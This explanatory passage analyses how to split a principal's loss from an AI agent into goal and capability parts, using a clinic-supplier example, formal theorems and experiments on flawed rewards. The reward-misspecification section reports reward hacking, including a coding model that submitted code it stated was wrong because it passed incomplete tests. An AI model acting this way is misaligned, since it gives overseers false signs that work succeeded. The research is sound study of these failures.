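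Three components can be corrected in six orders:

| Order of correction | Goal part | Belief part | Planning part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, beliefs, planner | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Objective, planner, beliefs | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Beliefs, objective, planner | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Beliefs, planner, objective | 80 | 0 | −35 |
| Planner, objective, beliefs | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Planner, beliefs, objective | 80 | −35 | 0 |
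| Average (rounded) | 36.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Another weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on how finely the evaluator divides capability into components. If we treat beliefs and planning as one component, this agent has the same four values as the original one, and the average is 47.5 for the goal and −2.5 for capability. If we count them as two, the averages become 36.7 and 8.3, so the capability part changes from slightly negative to positive even though the agent is the same. The averages differ because the goal part is 80 only when the objective is corrected last, which happens in half of the orders with two components and a third of them with three.

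One remedy is to average over only the four orders in which beliefs and planning are adjacent. The goal part is then 47.5 again, and beliefs and planning get −1.25 each. But the evaluator must still decide which components belong together.

Reporting the interactions separately also gets more complicated. The single corrections are worth 15, 0 and 0. The only pair that interacts is beliefs and planning, with a term of −35, and a three-way term of 65 brings the total to 45.

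### How much the oracle knows

In the clinic example, the facts determine the outcome, so a true model predicts it exactly. In other settings, an oracle might know only the probability of each outcome, or it might also know which one will occur. The choice between these oracles can make a large difference. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests planners on past events, for example by asking which heading would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it met. A planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the particular disturbance reached the goal in 14–23% of events, while a planner that also observed the disturbance reached it in all of them.

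If the evaluator's oracle could see the disturbance, all of that difference would count as capability shortfall, though most people would call some of it bad luck. The oracle's information has to match the benchmark for V*, which also determined whether Alice's loss on her box was 1.67 or zero. If V* is the best an agent could do knowing only the odds, then the oracle should also know only the odds.

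The lower scores may also have a second cause. The planner without the outcome chose the command with the smallest expected squared distance from the goal, while the test counted how often the boat got close enough. These objectives differ, so *Counterfactual World Models* warns that the planner's score is not an upper limit on success. Part of the loss that seems to come from not knowing the current may instead come from optimizing the wrong objective.

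### How much loss a wrong model can cause

Measuring a capability part exactly requires knowing both the agent's beliefs and the truth. With less information, it may still be possible to bound it. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a result of this kind, the simulation lemma, for agents that learn about their environment by acting in it. They modelled the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities and the agent receives payoffs along the way. The agent estimates these probabilities and payoffs from experience and needs to know when its estimates are good enough to rely on.

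The lemma guarantees that any given policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in the world if every estimate is close enough to the truth. Errors on the order of (ε/NTG)² or smaller are enough to keep the difference below ε over T steps, where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return over those steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that researchers now commonly use. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a payoff by a discount factor γ. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected payoffs and ε_T the largest total error in the probabilities of the next state. For any policy, the model's estimate of its value is then wrong by at most

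ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

This limit can be very loose. With γ at 0.99, correct payoffs and an ε_T of 0.1, it comes to 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. The formula in effect counts the same probability as misplaced again at every step. Lobel and Parr track how much probability is left to misplace and derive a limit of about 83 for the same figures. They also construct a case that reaches their limit exactly, which proves that their formula can't be improved without further assumptions.

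The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, whereas a value loss compares two policies in one world. A short argument connects them. Let π* be the best policy in the real world, π̂ the best policy according to the model, and V̂ the value that the model assigns. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are errors in the model's estimates, which the lemma limits. The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy according to the model. The loss is therefore at most twice the lemma's limit. For an agent with the clinic's objective and the original false beliefs, π* is buying from W and π̂ is buying from X, and the brackets are

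(100 − 50) + (50 − 70) + (70 − 70) = 30

This is the capability part when the clinic corrects the objective first. The agent's largest estimation error is 50, for W, so the general limit is 100, which is correct but not very informative.

The argument also assumes a good planner when it bounds the middle bracket. Kearns and Singh's agent computes its policies with value iteration, which finds the best policy for a given model. If a weak planner chose a policy that fell short of the model's best by δ, the middle bracket could be as large as δ, and the limit on the loss would rise by δ, an increase that better estimates would not reduce.

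The lemma is much less useful to the principal when the agent has the wrong objective. It can limit how far the agent falls short in discounts, but the clinic does not care about discounts for their own sake. Suppose Z offered a discount of 60.1, just above Y's 60, and the agent believed Z's discount was 59.9. Correcting that error of 0.2 would move the purchase from Y to Z and leave the clinic 35 points worse off. A tiny error can change the choice between two nearly tied options, and the lemma does not limit how much that change matters to the clinic. So small model errors guarantee a small capability part only if the objective is right.

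The lemma has one term for payoffs and one for probabilities, which could be read as a goal part and a capability part. Other bounds could be read the same way. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) has separate terms for errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that chooses between candidate actions by simulating the consequences of each for H steps and evaluating the result. The agent's estimate of any candidate's value is wrong by at most Hε_sim + ε_eval, where ε_sim bounds the simulation error at each step and ε_eval bounds the evaluation error. It can therefore lose at most twice that sum.

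But these terms add up to an upper bound on the loss, which can be far lower. Errors may cancel, as they do for the clinic's agent, which loses 45 with both faults but would lose 80 with the wrong objective alone. An error in the reward could also come from a false belief about what the principal wants rather than a goal fault, as when the agent misread the clinic's old invoices. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* also covers models that estimate the value of each candidate directly, without simulating anything. These models have only one error term, so their loss cannot be split this way.

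### Five sources that do not add up

A recent proposal lists more causes and makes no attempt to add them. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, is concerned with personal assistants that act for someone under a standing mandate, a revocable record of what they may do on that person's behalf. Definition 4.20 of the paper introduces "agency loss":

agency loss = V_J(b^J) − V_J(b*)

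V_J is value as judged from the mandate, b^J is the behaviour the mandate would rate highest, and b* is what the agent chose. The judgement uses the evaluator's best evidence about the situation, so it can count errors the agent is unaware of. This loss is nearly the same as L, but it covers only authorised behaviour. Ferreira scores unauthorised acts separately so that an act that happens to turn out well cannot count as a negative loss.

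Ferreira attributes agency loss to five sources: mandate, authority, information, coordination and adaptation. Each has its own symbol, but the definition describes them as "classified, not summed". Ferreira does not claim that they add up to the agency loss, because they may overlap and it may not be possible to measure them all separately. The definition also has no rule for interactions between sources. If two sources produce a loss jointly, an evaluator may attribute it to both.

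This avoids false precision, but it gives the clinic manager little help in choosing a repair. The agent's pursuit of discounts would be a mandate problem, since Ferreira's mandate category includes agents whose priorities poorly reflect what the principal authorised. The false beliefs are harder to classify. Ferreira's definition mentions agents that act on incomplete information, which suggests that the beliefs belong under the information source, but the paper's table describes that source as the principal's inability to see what the agent is doing. Ferreira also insists that agency loss is not capability failure, although a loss from acting on incomplete information would be a capability shortfall by the definitions used for the clinic.

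Someone could divide a loss among the five labeled sources by specifying what the agent would have done without each one. That would mean evaluating 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected sources, and the sources can be corrected in 120 different orders. It would also require knowing the agent's objective and beliefs, which the clinic example states but nobody can observe directly in a real system.

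## When more capability or the right objective lowers the principal's value

Giving the clinic's agent true beliefs while changing nothing else lowered the clinic's value by 35 points. That result might be specific to the four invented suppliers in the example, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about incomplete objectives that covers a much wider class of cases, in which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

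In their model, a human values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better for her. She can describe only J of them to a robot, where J is less than L, so the robot's objective (the "proxy utility") ignores the rest. A constraint function C(s) represents limited resources. It rises with every attribute of the state s, and states where C(s) is above zero are impossible. When C(s) is zero, the robot can therefore increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually and, given enough time, maximizes the proxy utility.

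If the process settles, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. While any omitted attribute is above its floor, the robot can raise proxy utility by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This happens even if the robot's objective doesn't reward lowering the omitted attributes, because lowering them frees resources without reducing proxy utility.

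This might not be a disaster, since the floors could be high or the gains elsewhere could be worth the sacrifice. The main theorem gives the condition under which the human is bound to lose. For every utility level u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u to her must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If so, for any u, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot eventually drives her utility to u or below, whichever attributes she put in the proxy. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy lets the robot optimise fully while her utility keeps returning to a fixed level or better.

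Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. It is enough that sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, that U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that every attribute always costs at least some minimum amount. That doesn't seem an exotic set of preferences.

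Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, their squares may total at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The system starts with 2 points each of revenue and quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17.6. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and quality reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The fall stops there because negative amounts, once squared, also count towards the limit. The theorem covers constraints where cutting an attribute always frees resources, and under those constraints only the floor on an attribute's value stops the fall.

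So the theorem applies to an optimiser that runs to completion. These designers would have got the best available result from a weaker one that stopped halfway.

### When the principal still gains

The theorem does not apply if the robot leaves the omitted attributes exactly as it found them. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in the principal's utility. But the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it, and the gain may be zero. If the recommendation system above had to keep diversity and well-being at 6.8, it would already be at the resource limit and could not improve.

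She can also update the proxy as the robot works, or switch the robot off. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and her safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider an "efficient" robot, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small steps by an efficient robot are sure to help her. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. Revenue and quality start at 0.25 and the other two at about 0.07, so revenue and quality are the right proxy at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds, which is exactly when further optimisation becomes harmful.

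Combining both remedies can take the principal to the best possible state. At each step she gives the robot only the most and least sensitive attributes, and it leaves the others unchanged. These results require a smooth, concave utility function and smooth, convex constraint functions. The guarantee for the efficient robot also requires it to change the world slowly enough for her to react, which limits its capability.

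### How much an objective has to contain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat an attribute as either included in the objective or left out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes without regard to how the agent produced them. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, so its value corresponds to V(g_A, c*).

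They compare this agent with two baselines. One is a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences, such as a humanoid robot with an untrained network that falls over and stays down. The other is a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary objective, which might change the world beyond recognition. They expect the second to be far worse, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of the two baselines.

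To stay above the threshold V†, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits about the true reward, under the theorem's assumptions. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is

D = V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))

where v is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D grows as v approaches zero. The division by p reflects the need for a contingency plan, because a safe outcome is no use to an agent that cannot reach it, and it then needs to know of another.

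This requirement varies enormously with the inputs. With V† at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. They treat a coding agent's outcome as the entire record of what it will observe, so specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and the plan might need millions or billions of them. They offer these figures as illustrations, without measuring them.

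The proof also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences are surely more regular than this. The theorems make a good case that extreme competence can be more dangerous than incompetence under a fixed objective, but a weaker case that no realistic amount of preference data would be enough.

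Marklund and colleagues' last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is about limiting capability. The agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for straying from the best uninformed policies, so a smaller λ means weaker optimisation. If policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out differently, then for any positive information budget, some combination of proxy and λ does better on average than the best uninformed policies. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is suitable. It also assumes that the objective is fixed in advance, and Marklund and colleagues expect continual updates to do better.

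### Experiments with flawed rewards

Some of the early experimental evidence comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward, to train agents on nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulated environments. They then scored the agents on the true reward. Increasing the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment, reduced the true reward for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some model size and the true reward dropped sharply.

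One proxy for traffic control replaced average commuting time with average speed. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. This kept highway traffic moving at speed, but the average commute got longer because the car on the ramp was stuck.

An insulin-dosing agent learned to minimise health risk, but the patient in the example cared about cost. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger model's treatment cost more than it saved. A patient willing to pay for lower risk would not have been worse off, so the loss depends on Pan and colleagues' choice of a principal who cared about cost.

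They also varied capability in other ways. In a simulated epidemic, the agent set the level of social distancing with an objective that ignored political cost. More testing gave it a more accurate picture of infections, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. This small effect comes from the experiment closest to giving the clinic's agent a correct stock list.

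Some flawed proxies caused no harm. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. A designer could not easily have identified the harmful proxies by checking whether they correlated with the true reward, because the correlation was positive in most of the cases where the true reward fell.

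Language models show the same divergence. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models to pass an incomplete set of tests and checked the models' programs against the complete set. The pass rate on the incomplete set rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete set peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

Training can change a model's objective as well as its skill, so attributing all of that collapse to added capability would be a mistake. Late in training, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a program did not solve the problem, then submitted it because it would pass the tests. Beigi and colleagues also reduced this behaviour by removing certain patterns from the model's internal activity, with little loss of coding accuracy. The model apparently could still program but had learned to pursue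 a different objective.

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and varies only the amount of search for a high proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In some cases the true reward fell from the start as n increased. In others it fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly at large n, so even a clear downward trend did not show what stronger optimisation would do.

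Experiments that vary model size are more favourable to capability. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions against a weak automatic grader. The share of newly credited items that did not deserve credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. But the larger models earned more reward from a stronger reference panel. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that size reduced reward hacking in models that answer questions about images, though the rate was still 11.9% in the best case at 32 billion parameters. The shrinking gap in *SpecBench* fits this pattern.

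*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) suggests how both kinds of result can be true. It reports training models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed AI judge. When the judge gave only its answer, larger models did better throughout. When the judge reasoned first, the largest model reached the highest peak but began to decline at about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter model began to decline at about step 320, and the two smallest were still near their peaks at the end. Another learned model scored quality, and the paper cautions that these curves do not identify a mechanism. Still, a large model may do more of what the principal wants at first and also start exploiting flaws in the objective sooner.

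### When the right objective makes a limited agent worse

A limited agent may serve its designer better with an objective different from the designer's. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) distinguishes the reward that expresses the designer's goals from the internal reward that the agent maximises.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird moves around a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird observes its location, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm in its square. It can plan far ahead, but its world model treats its current observation as the complete state of the world, so the bird cannot take account of having just found a corridor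 empty.

The internal reward has two terms:

β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so the second term rewards actions it hasn't tried recently. Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights that led to the most worms eaten, and found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. Their average rates give the following totals over 200,000 steps:

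| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Limited bird with the designer's reward | 2 |
| Bird that moves at random | 1,200 |
| Limited bird with the best internal reward | 14,900 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 23,060 |

With the designer's own reward, the limited bird did far worse than chance. It probably kept returning to where it had once found a worm because it had learned that worms appear there. But no worm would appear there again until the bird had eaten one elsewhere. The novelty term rewards the bird for moving on, so it patrols the corridors and eats the worms it finds.

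The bird with the internal reward falls 8,160 worms short of the last bird, which we use as the benchmark. If we correct its objective first, the goal part of this shortfall is 2 − 14,900 = −14,898 and the capability part is 23,060 − 2 = 23,058. The wrong objective made up for most of the damage from the bird's poor world model.

The goal part can be negative only if someone corrects the objective while other faults remain. The last correction, whichever it is, brings the agent to V*. No available policy is worth more than V*, so the last part is never negative. Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited how far ahead a bird could plan. At intermediate depths the internal reward helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would. At a depth of eight or more, the bird planned well enough that the designer's reward worked perfectly, so no other reward could improve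 on it.

This does not mean that a random error in the objective is likely to help. Sorg and colleagues chose the internal reward by testing candidates against the designer's goals, which requires a good simulation and a clear statement of those goals. In a later pair of experiments, rewards tuned for one environment worked almost as well in another where the agent's model failed for a different reason, so the result was not just a lucky fit to one grid. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) later introduced a way to adjust the reward from experience during the agent's lifetime.

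Someone could also object that the bird's objective was never wrong and that the novelty term is a search habit of the planner. The goal part would then be zero, and the whole 8,160 would be a capability shortfall. The formula π = p(g, m) is consistent with both descriptions, and the bird behaves the same under either.

### "Most of the loss is a capability problem"

Both surprises can occur in the same agent. Suppose the clinic's agent knows that Z is in stock but has an old price list, which gives Z's discount as 30, and a mistaken report that Z is worth 90 to the clinic. Its other beliefs are as before. Because it seeks discounts, it still buys from Y, and the clinic loses 45 points. If it were given only the clinic's objective, it would buy from Z because of the report, and if it were given only true beliefs, it would buy from Z because of the real discount. The clinic loses another 35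 points with either repair alone but recovers the full 45 with both. Averaging over the two orders assigns 22.5 points to each cause, which makes the problem look mild and evenly shared.

When an evaluator says that most of an agent's loss is a capability problem, they could mean that the same agent with the right objective would still lose most of that amount. This is true of the original clinic agent, which would still lose 30 of the 45 points. But a listener will probably think that a more capable version would recover most of the loss, and for that agent the opposite is true. The claim is safe to act on only if the evaluator specifies which objective the agent will have when its capability improves.

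It also needs to specify the size of the improvement. The capability part compares an agent with a faultless one, and most upgrades leave an agent well short of faultless. The recommendation system's designers would gain from a little more optimisation but lose from a lot. With some of the best-of-n selectors, a little more optimisation did harm, and a lot more reversed some of that harm.

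## Scoring alignment and capability separately

An evaluator who doesn't know what an agent would do after each repair can still try to score the agent as it is, both on how closely its objective matches the principal's and on how well it pursues whatever objective it has. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines a pair of scores like this. The paper is mainly about groups of people who each delegate to an AI agent, such as passengers whose self-driving cars compete for the same road. It also defines two scores for how well the agents cooperate, which don't matter with one principal and one agent.

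Sourbut and colleagues list conditions that the scores should satisfy. One is that alignment and capability must be independent, meaning that every combination of the two must be possible. Their scores meet this condition because alignment depends only on the agent's and the principal's utility functions, while capability depends on what the agent does, judged by its own utility function. With the agent and its behaviour fixed, changing the principal's utility function can produce any alignment score without affecting the capability score.

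### Alignment as a distance

The clinic's values and the agent's discounts are on different scales, so we can't compare them directly. Doubling all the discounts, or adding 10 to each, would not change which supplier the agent prefers. Sourbut and colleagues therefore normalise both utility functions first. In their experiments they subtract the average over all the options, then divide by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. If d is the Euclidean distance between the two normalised functions, then

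alignment = 1 − d/2

The distance is at most 2, so the score runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

| Supplier | Value to the clinic | Normalised | Discount | Normalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 0.673 | 40 | −0.535 | 1.207 |
| X | 70 | 0.152 | 50 | −0.267 | 0.419 |
| Y | 55 | −0.108 | 60 | 0 | −0.108 |
| Z | 20 | −0.716 | 90 | 0.802 | −1.518 |

The clinic's values average 61.25 and have a centred norm of 57.6. The discounts average 60 and have a centred norm of 37.4. The distance d is 1.987, so the alignment score is about 0.006.

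The score is this low because the discounts rank the four suppliers in the reverse of the clinic's order. It is not quite zero because preferences, as Sourbut and colleagues define them, also cover gambles, and the clinic and the agent agree about some of these. For the clinic, a coin toss between W and Z is worth 60 on average, while buying from Y is worth 55. The coin toss is also better for the agent, with an average discount of 65 against Y's 60.

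With this norm, d equals √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of values, here −0.974. This formula helps interpret scores in the middle of the range. For example, two uncorrelated utility functions have an alignment of 0.29, not 0.5.

Other norms would give other scores. Measuring distance by the single largest difference, after scaling each function to run from −1 to 1, would give the clinic's agent exactly 0. Sourbut and colleagues exclude that norm because it can give the lowest score to preferences that aren't opposite. In their example, one party values three outcomes at −1, 0 and 1, and another values them at 1, 1 and −1. The second party would count as maximally misaligned with the first, although the reverse of the first party's preferences is 1, 0 and −1.

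### Capability as a share of what was attainable

For capability, Sourbut and colleagues ask how much of its own attainable utility the agent secures. With u for the agent's utility function, the score for a single agent is

capability = (u(chosen option) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

The clinic's agent got a discount of 60 when the lowest was 40 and the highest 90, so its capability is (60 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.4. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting the strategies open to an agent instead, but an agent can sometimes do better with fewer options. They also wanted a score that does not depend on how the agent goes wrong, so theirs doesn't distinguish false beliefs from weak planning.

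An agent that wanted discounts but picked suppliers at random would also average 60 and score 0.4 for capability, and its alignment would be 0.006, the same as the original agent's. But its orders would lose the clinic 38.75 points on average, while the original agent's orders lose it 45. The two scores together therefore don't determine the size of the loss, let alone how to divide it between capability shortfall and goal divergence.

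The four combinations of objective and beliefs have these scores:

| Objective | Beliefs | Purchase | Alignment | Capability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | The agent's own | Y | 0.006 | 0.4 | 45 |
| The clinic's | The agent's own | X | 1 | 0.625 | 30 |
| Discount | True | Z | 0.006 | 1 | 80 |
| The clinic's | True | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has the same beliefs and planner in the first two rows, but its capability score rises from 0.4 to 0.625 when its objective changes. The independence condition permits this because it requires every combination of scores to be possible but doesn't require the capability score to stay the same when the objective is corrected. Someone using the score to check whether a developer had changed only the objective would wrongly conclude that the agent had also become more competent.

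Both scores also depend on options nobody would choose. Sourbut and colleagues considered giving more weight to the outcomes the agent is likely to bring about, but decided against it. The agent's capability affects which outcomes those are, so the alignment score would then partly reflect capability. They generally give every outcome some weight instead. Suppose a fifth supplier, V, is worth nothing to the clinic and offers no discount. The agent still buys from Y and the clinic still loses 45. But capability rises from 0.4 to 0.67, and alignment rises from 0.006 to 0.35 because the clinic and the agent now agree that V is terrible.

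### What the scores imply about the loss

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principal's loss that uses the alignment score. With one principal and one agent, it is

L ≤ (N_P / N_A) [u(a*) − u(a)] + 4K N_P (1 − alignment)

Here a* is the best option for the principal and a is the one the agent chose. N_P and N_A are the norms of the principal's and the agent's centred utilities, so the ratio N_P/N_A converts the agent's units into the principal's. K depends on the choice of norm, and K = 1 is large enough for the Euclidean norm.

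The term in square brackets is what the agent lost, by its own objective, by choosing a instead of a*. The rest allows for the difference between the two objectives. After normalisation, the two utility functions differ by at most d at any option, so the proof allows for a difference of d at a* and another at a, which makes 2d, or 4(1 − alignment).

For the clinic, a* is W and a is Y, so the limit is

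(57.6/37.4) × (40 − 60) + 4 × 57.6 × 0.9935 = −30.8 + 228.9 ≈ 198

The clinic actually lost 45 points and would have lost only 80 with the worst supplier, so a limit of 198 is useless. Most of the excess comes from assuming the largest possible disagreement at both W and Y. The actual differences are 1.207 at W and −0.108 at Y. The gap between them equals 75.8 points on the clinic's scale, and adding this to −30.8 gives the actual loss of 45.

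Those two figures are not a capability part and a goal part. If the agent had true beliefs and bought from Z, it would have no capability shortfall, yet the figures would be −77 and 157. The −77 reflects only how much better the agent does with its own choice than with W.

The limit can also fall while the loss rises. If the agent had true beliefs, the limit would fall from 198 to 152, but the clinic's loss would rise from 45 to 80. Sourbut and colleagues found in simulations that principals did better on average as each score rose, but in their main example they held the other scores at 0.9, and capability will usually help when alignment is that high. They also found that the limits were looser when the other scores were lower, and the clinic's agent is almost as badly aligned as possible.

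### Estimating the scores from records

So far we have assumed that the evaluator fully knows both utility functions. Sourbut and colleagues also asked how well someone could estimate the scores from a limited set of records, each containing an outcome and its value to both the agent and the principal. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate because every record adds another pair of values to compare. Capability is much harder because it requires comparing what the agent achieved with outcomes it could have reached but didn't, and an agent that always acts the same way leaves no record of those other outcomes.

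The records give an upper limit on capability if utilities are never negative and the records include everything that an agent of that capability might do. The limit is the worst recorded result divided by the best. An agent with the discount objective and a capability of 0.4 might buy from either Y or Z, so the limit would be 60/90, or 0.67. But the clinic's agent only ever buys from Y, so the clinic would divide 60 by 60 and conclude that the agent's capability could be anything up to 1.

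Sourbut and colleagues tested their estimates on 100 randomly generated games of various sizes and again found alignment far easier to infer than capability. They leave open whether stronger assumptions would improve the capability estimates.

Their result depends on records that include each outcome's value to the agent. The clinic could look up the discounts, but would do so only if it already suspected the agent of pursuing them. Unlike in the clinic's case, a trained AI system's objective may well be harder to determine than its abilities, because nobody can look up the objective, while an evaluator can test the abilities by giving the system tasks.

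### Goal-directedness relative to capability

Another measure starts from such tests. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its capabilities when someone gives it a goal. They call this goal-directedness and define it as

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average performance on the task, and R₀ is the average performance of random actions. R_c is the best average performance possible at the agent's level of capability. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it performs at chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the evaluator has misjudged what the agent can do.

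For the clinic's agent, with performance measured by the clinic's values, R is 55 and R₀ is 61.25. R_c is the value of the corrected-objective counterfactual, the purchase from X, which is worth 70. The score is therefore

(55 − 61.25) / (70 − 61.25) = −6.25 / 8.75 ≈ −0.71

The score is a ratio, so it does not divide the loss either, but the quantities used to compute it do. When the objective is corrected first, the goal part of the loss is R_c − R = 15 and the capability part is V* − R_c = 30. An evaluator who could estimate R_c for a real system could calculate this split without knowing the system's objective, provided that a difference in objective is the only thing keeping the system from R_c. To calculate the split when capability is corrected first, the evaluator would also need to know what the system would do with its own objective and true beliefs.

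The ratio is unreliable when full use of the agent's capabilities would barely beat chance. Suppose the agent also wrongly believed that X delivers late and is worth only 40 to the clinic. If it had the clinic's objective, it would then buy from Y, so R_c would be 55 and the score would be −6.25 divided by −6.25, or 1. The agent would count as fully goal-directed towards the clinic's values even though it cares only about discounts.

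Some earlier measures did not adjust for capability. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. The paper estimates this ratio with classifiers trained on small simulated environments with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often.

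This approach can detect that an agent is pursuing a goal without anyone naming the goal. But Everitt and colleagues object that Xu and Rivera's measure, like several others, doesn't separate goal-directedness from capability. An agent that pursued a definite goal with a bad planner might produce a policy that isn't near-optimal for any goal, and so appear to have none. The measure also can't show whether a single purchase is goal-directed. A random reward function is as likely to favour one supplier as another, so every choice would have a ratio of 1.

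### The block-tower tests

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world where the model types commands to measure, lift and stack blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. The model is told that measurements are noisy and that it can repeat them without limit. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error.

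There were four main tasks, each of which Everitt and colleagues broke into subtasks that they could also set separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
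| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, a random action had a 20% chance of replacing the model's own, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage had a 20% chance of appearing with the result.

To calculate R_c, Everitt and colleagues simulated a model that performs each part of the task as well as it performed the subtask alone. For Information Gathering, the simulation takes the true heights from one of the model's runs and adds to each an error drawn at random from those the model made in the height-estimation subtask. It then picks the two blocks that now seem highest and records their true combined height. R₀ comes from picking two blocks at random. For the other tasks, the simulation similarly draws a number of arrangements that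 the model generated, adds errors to their estimated heights, and then adds errors in picking and building the best one. They repeated this 10,000 times for each task and setting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm high. The possible two-block towers are 17, 16 and 15 cm, so random choice averages 16 cm. If a model's errors in the subtask were small enough for it to pick the best tower 80% of the time and the second best otherwise, R_c would be 16.8 cm. A model that actually averaged 16.4 cm would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, meaning it gained half of the advantage over random choice that its measuring ability could have given it.

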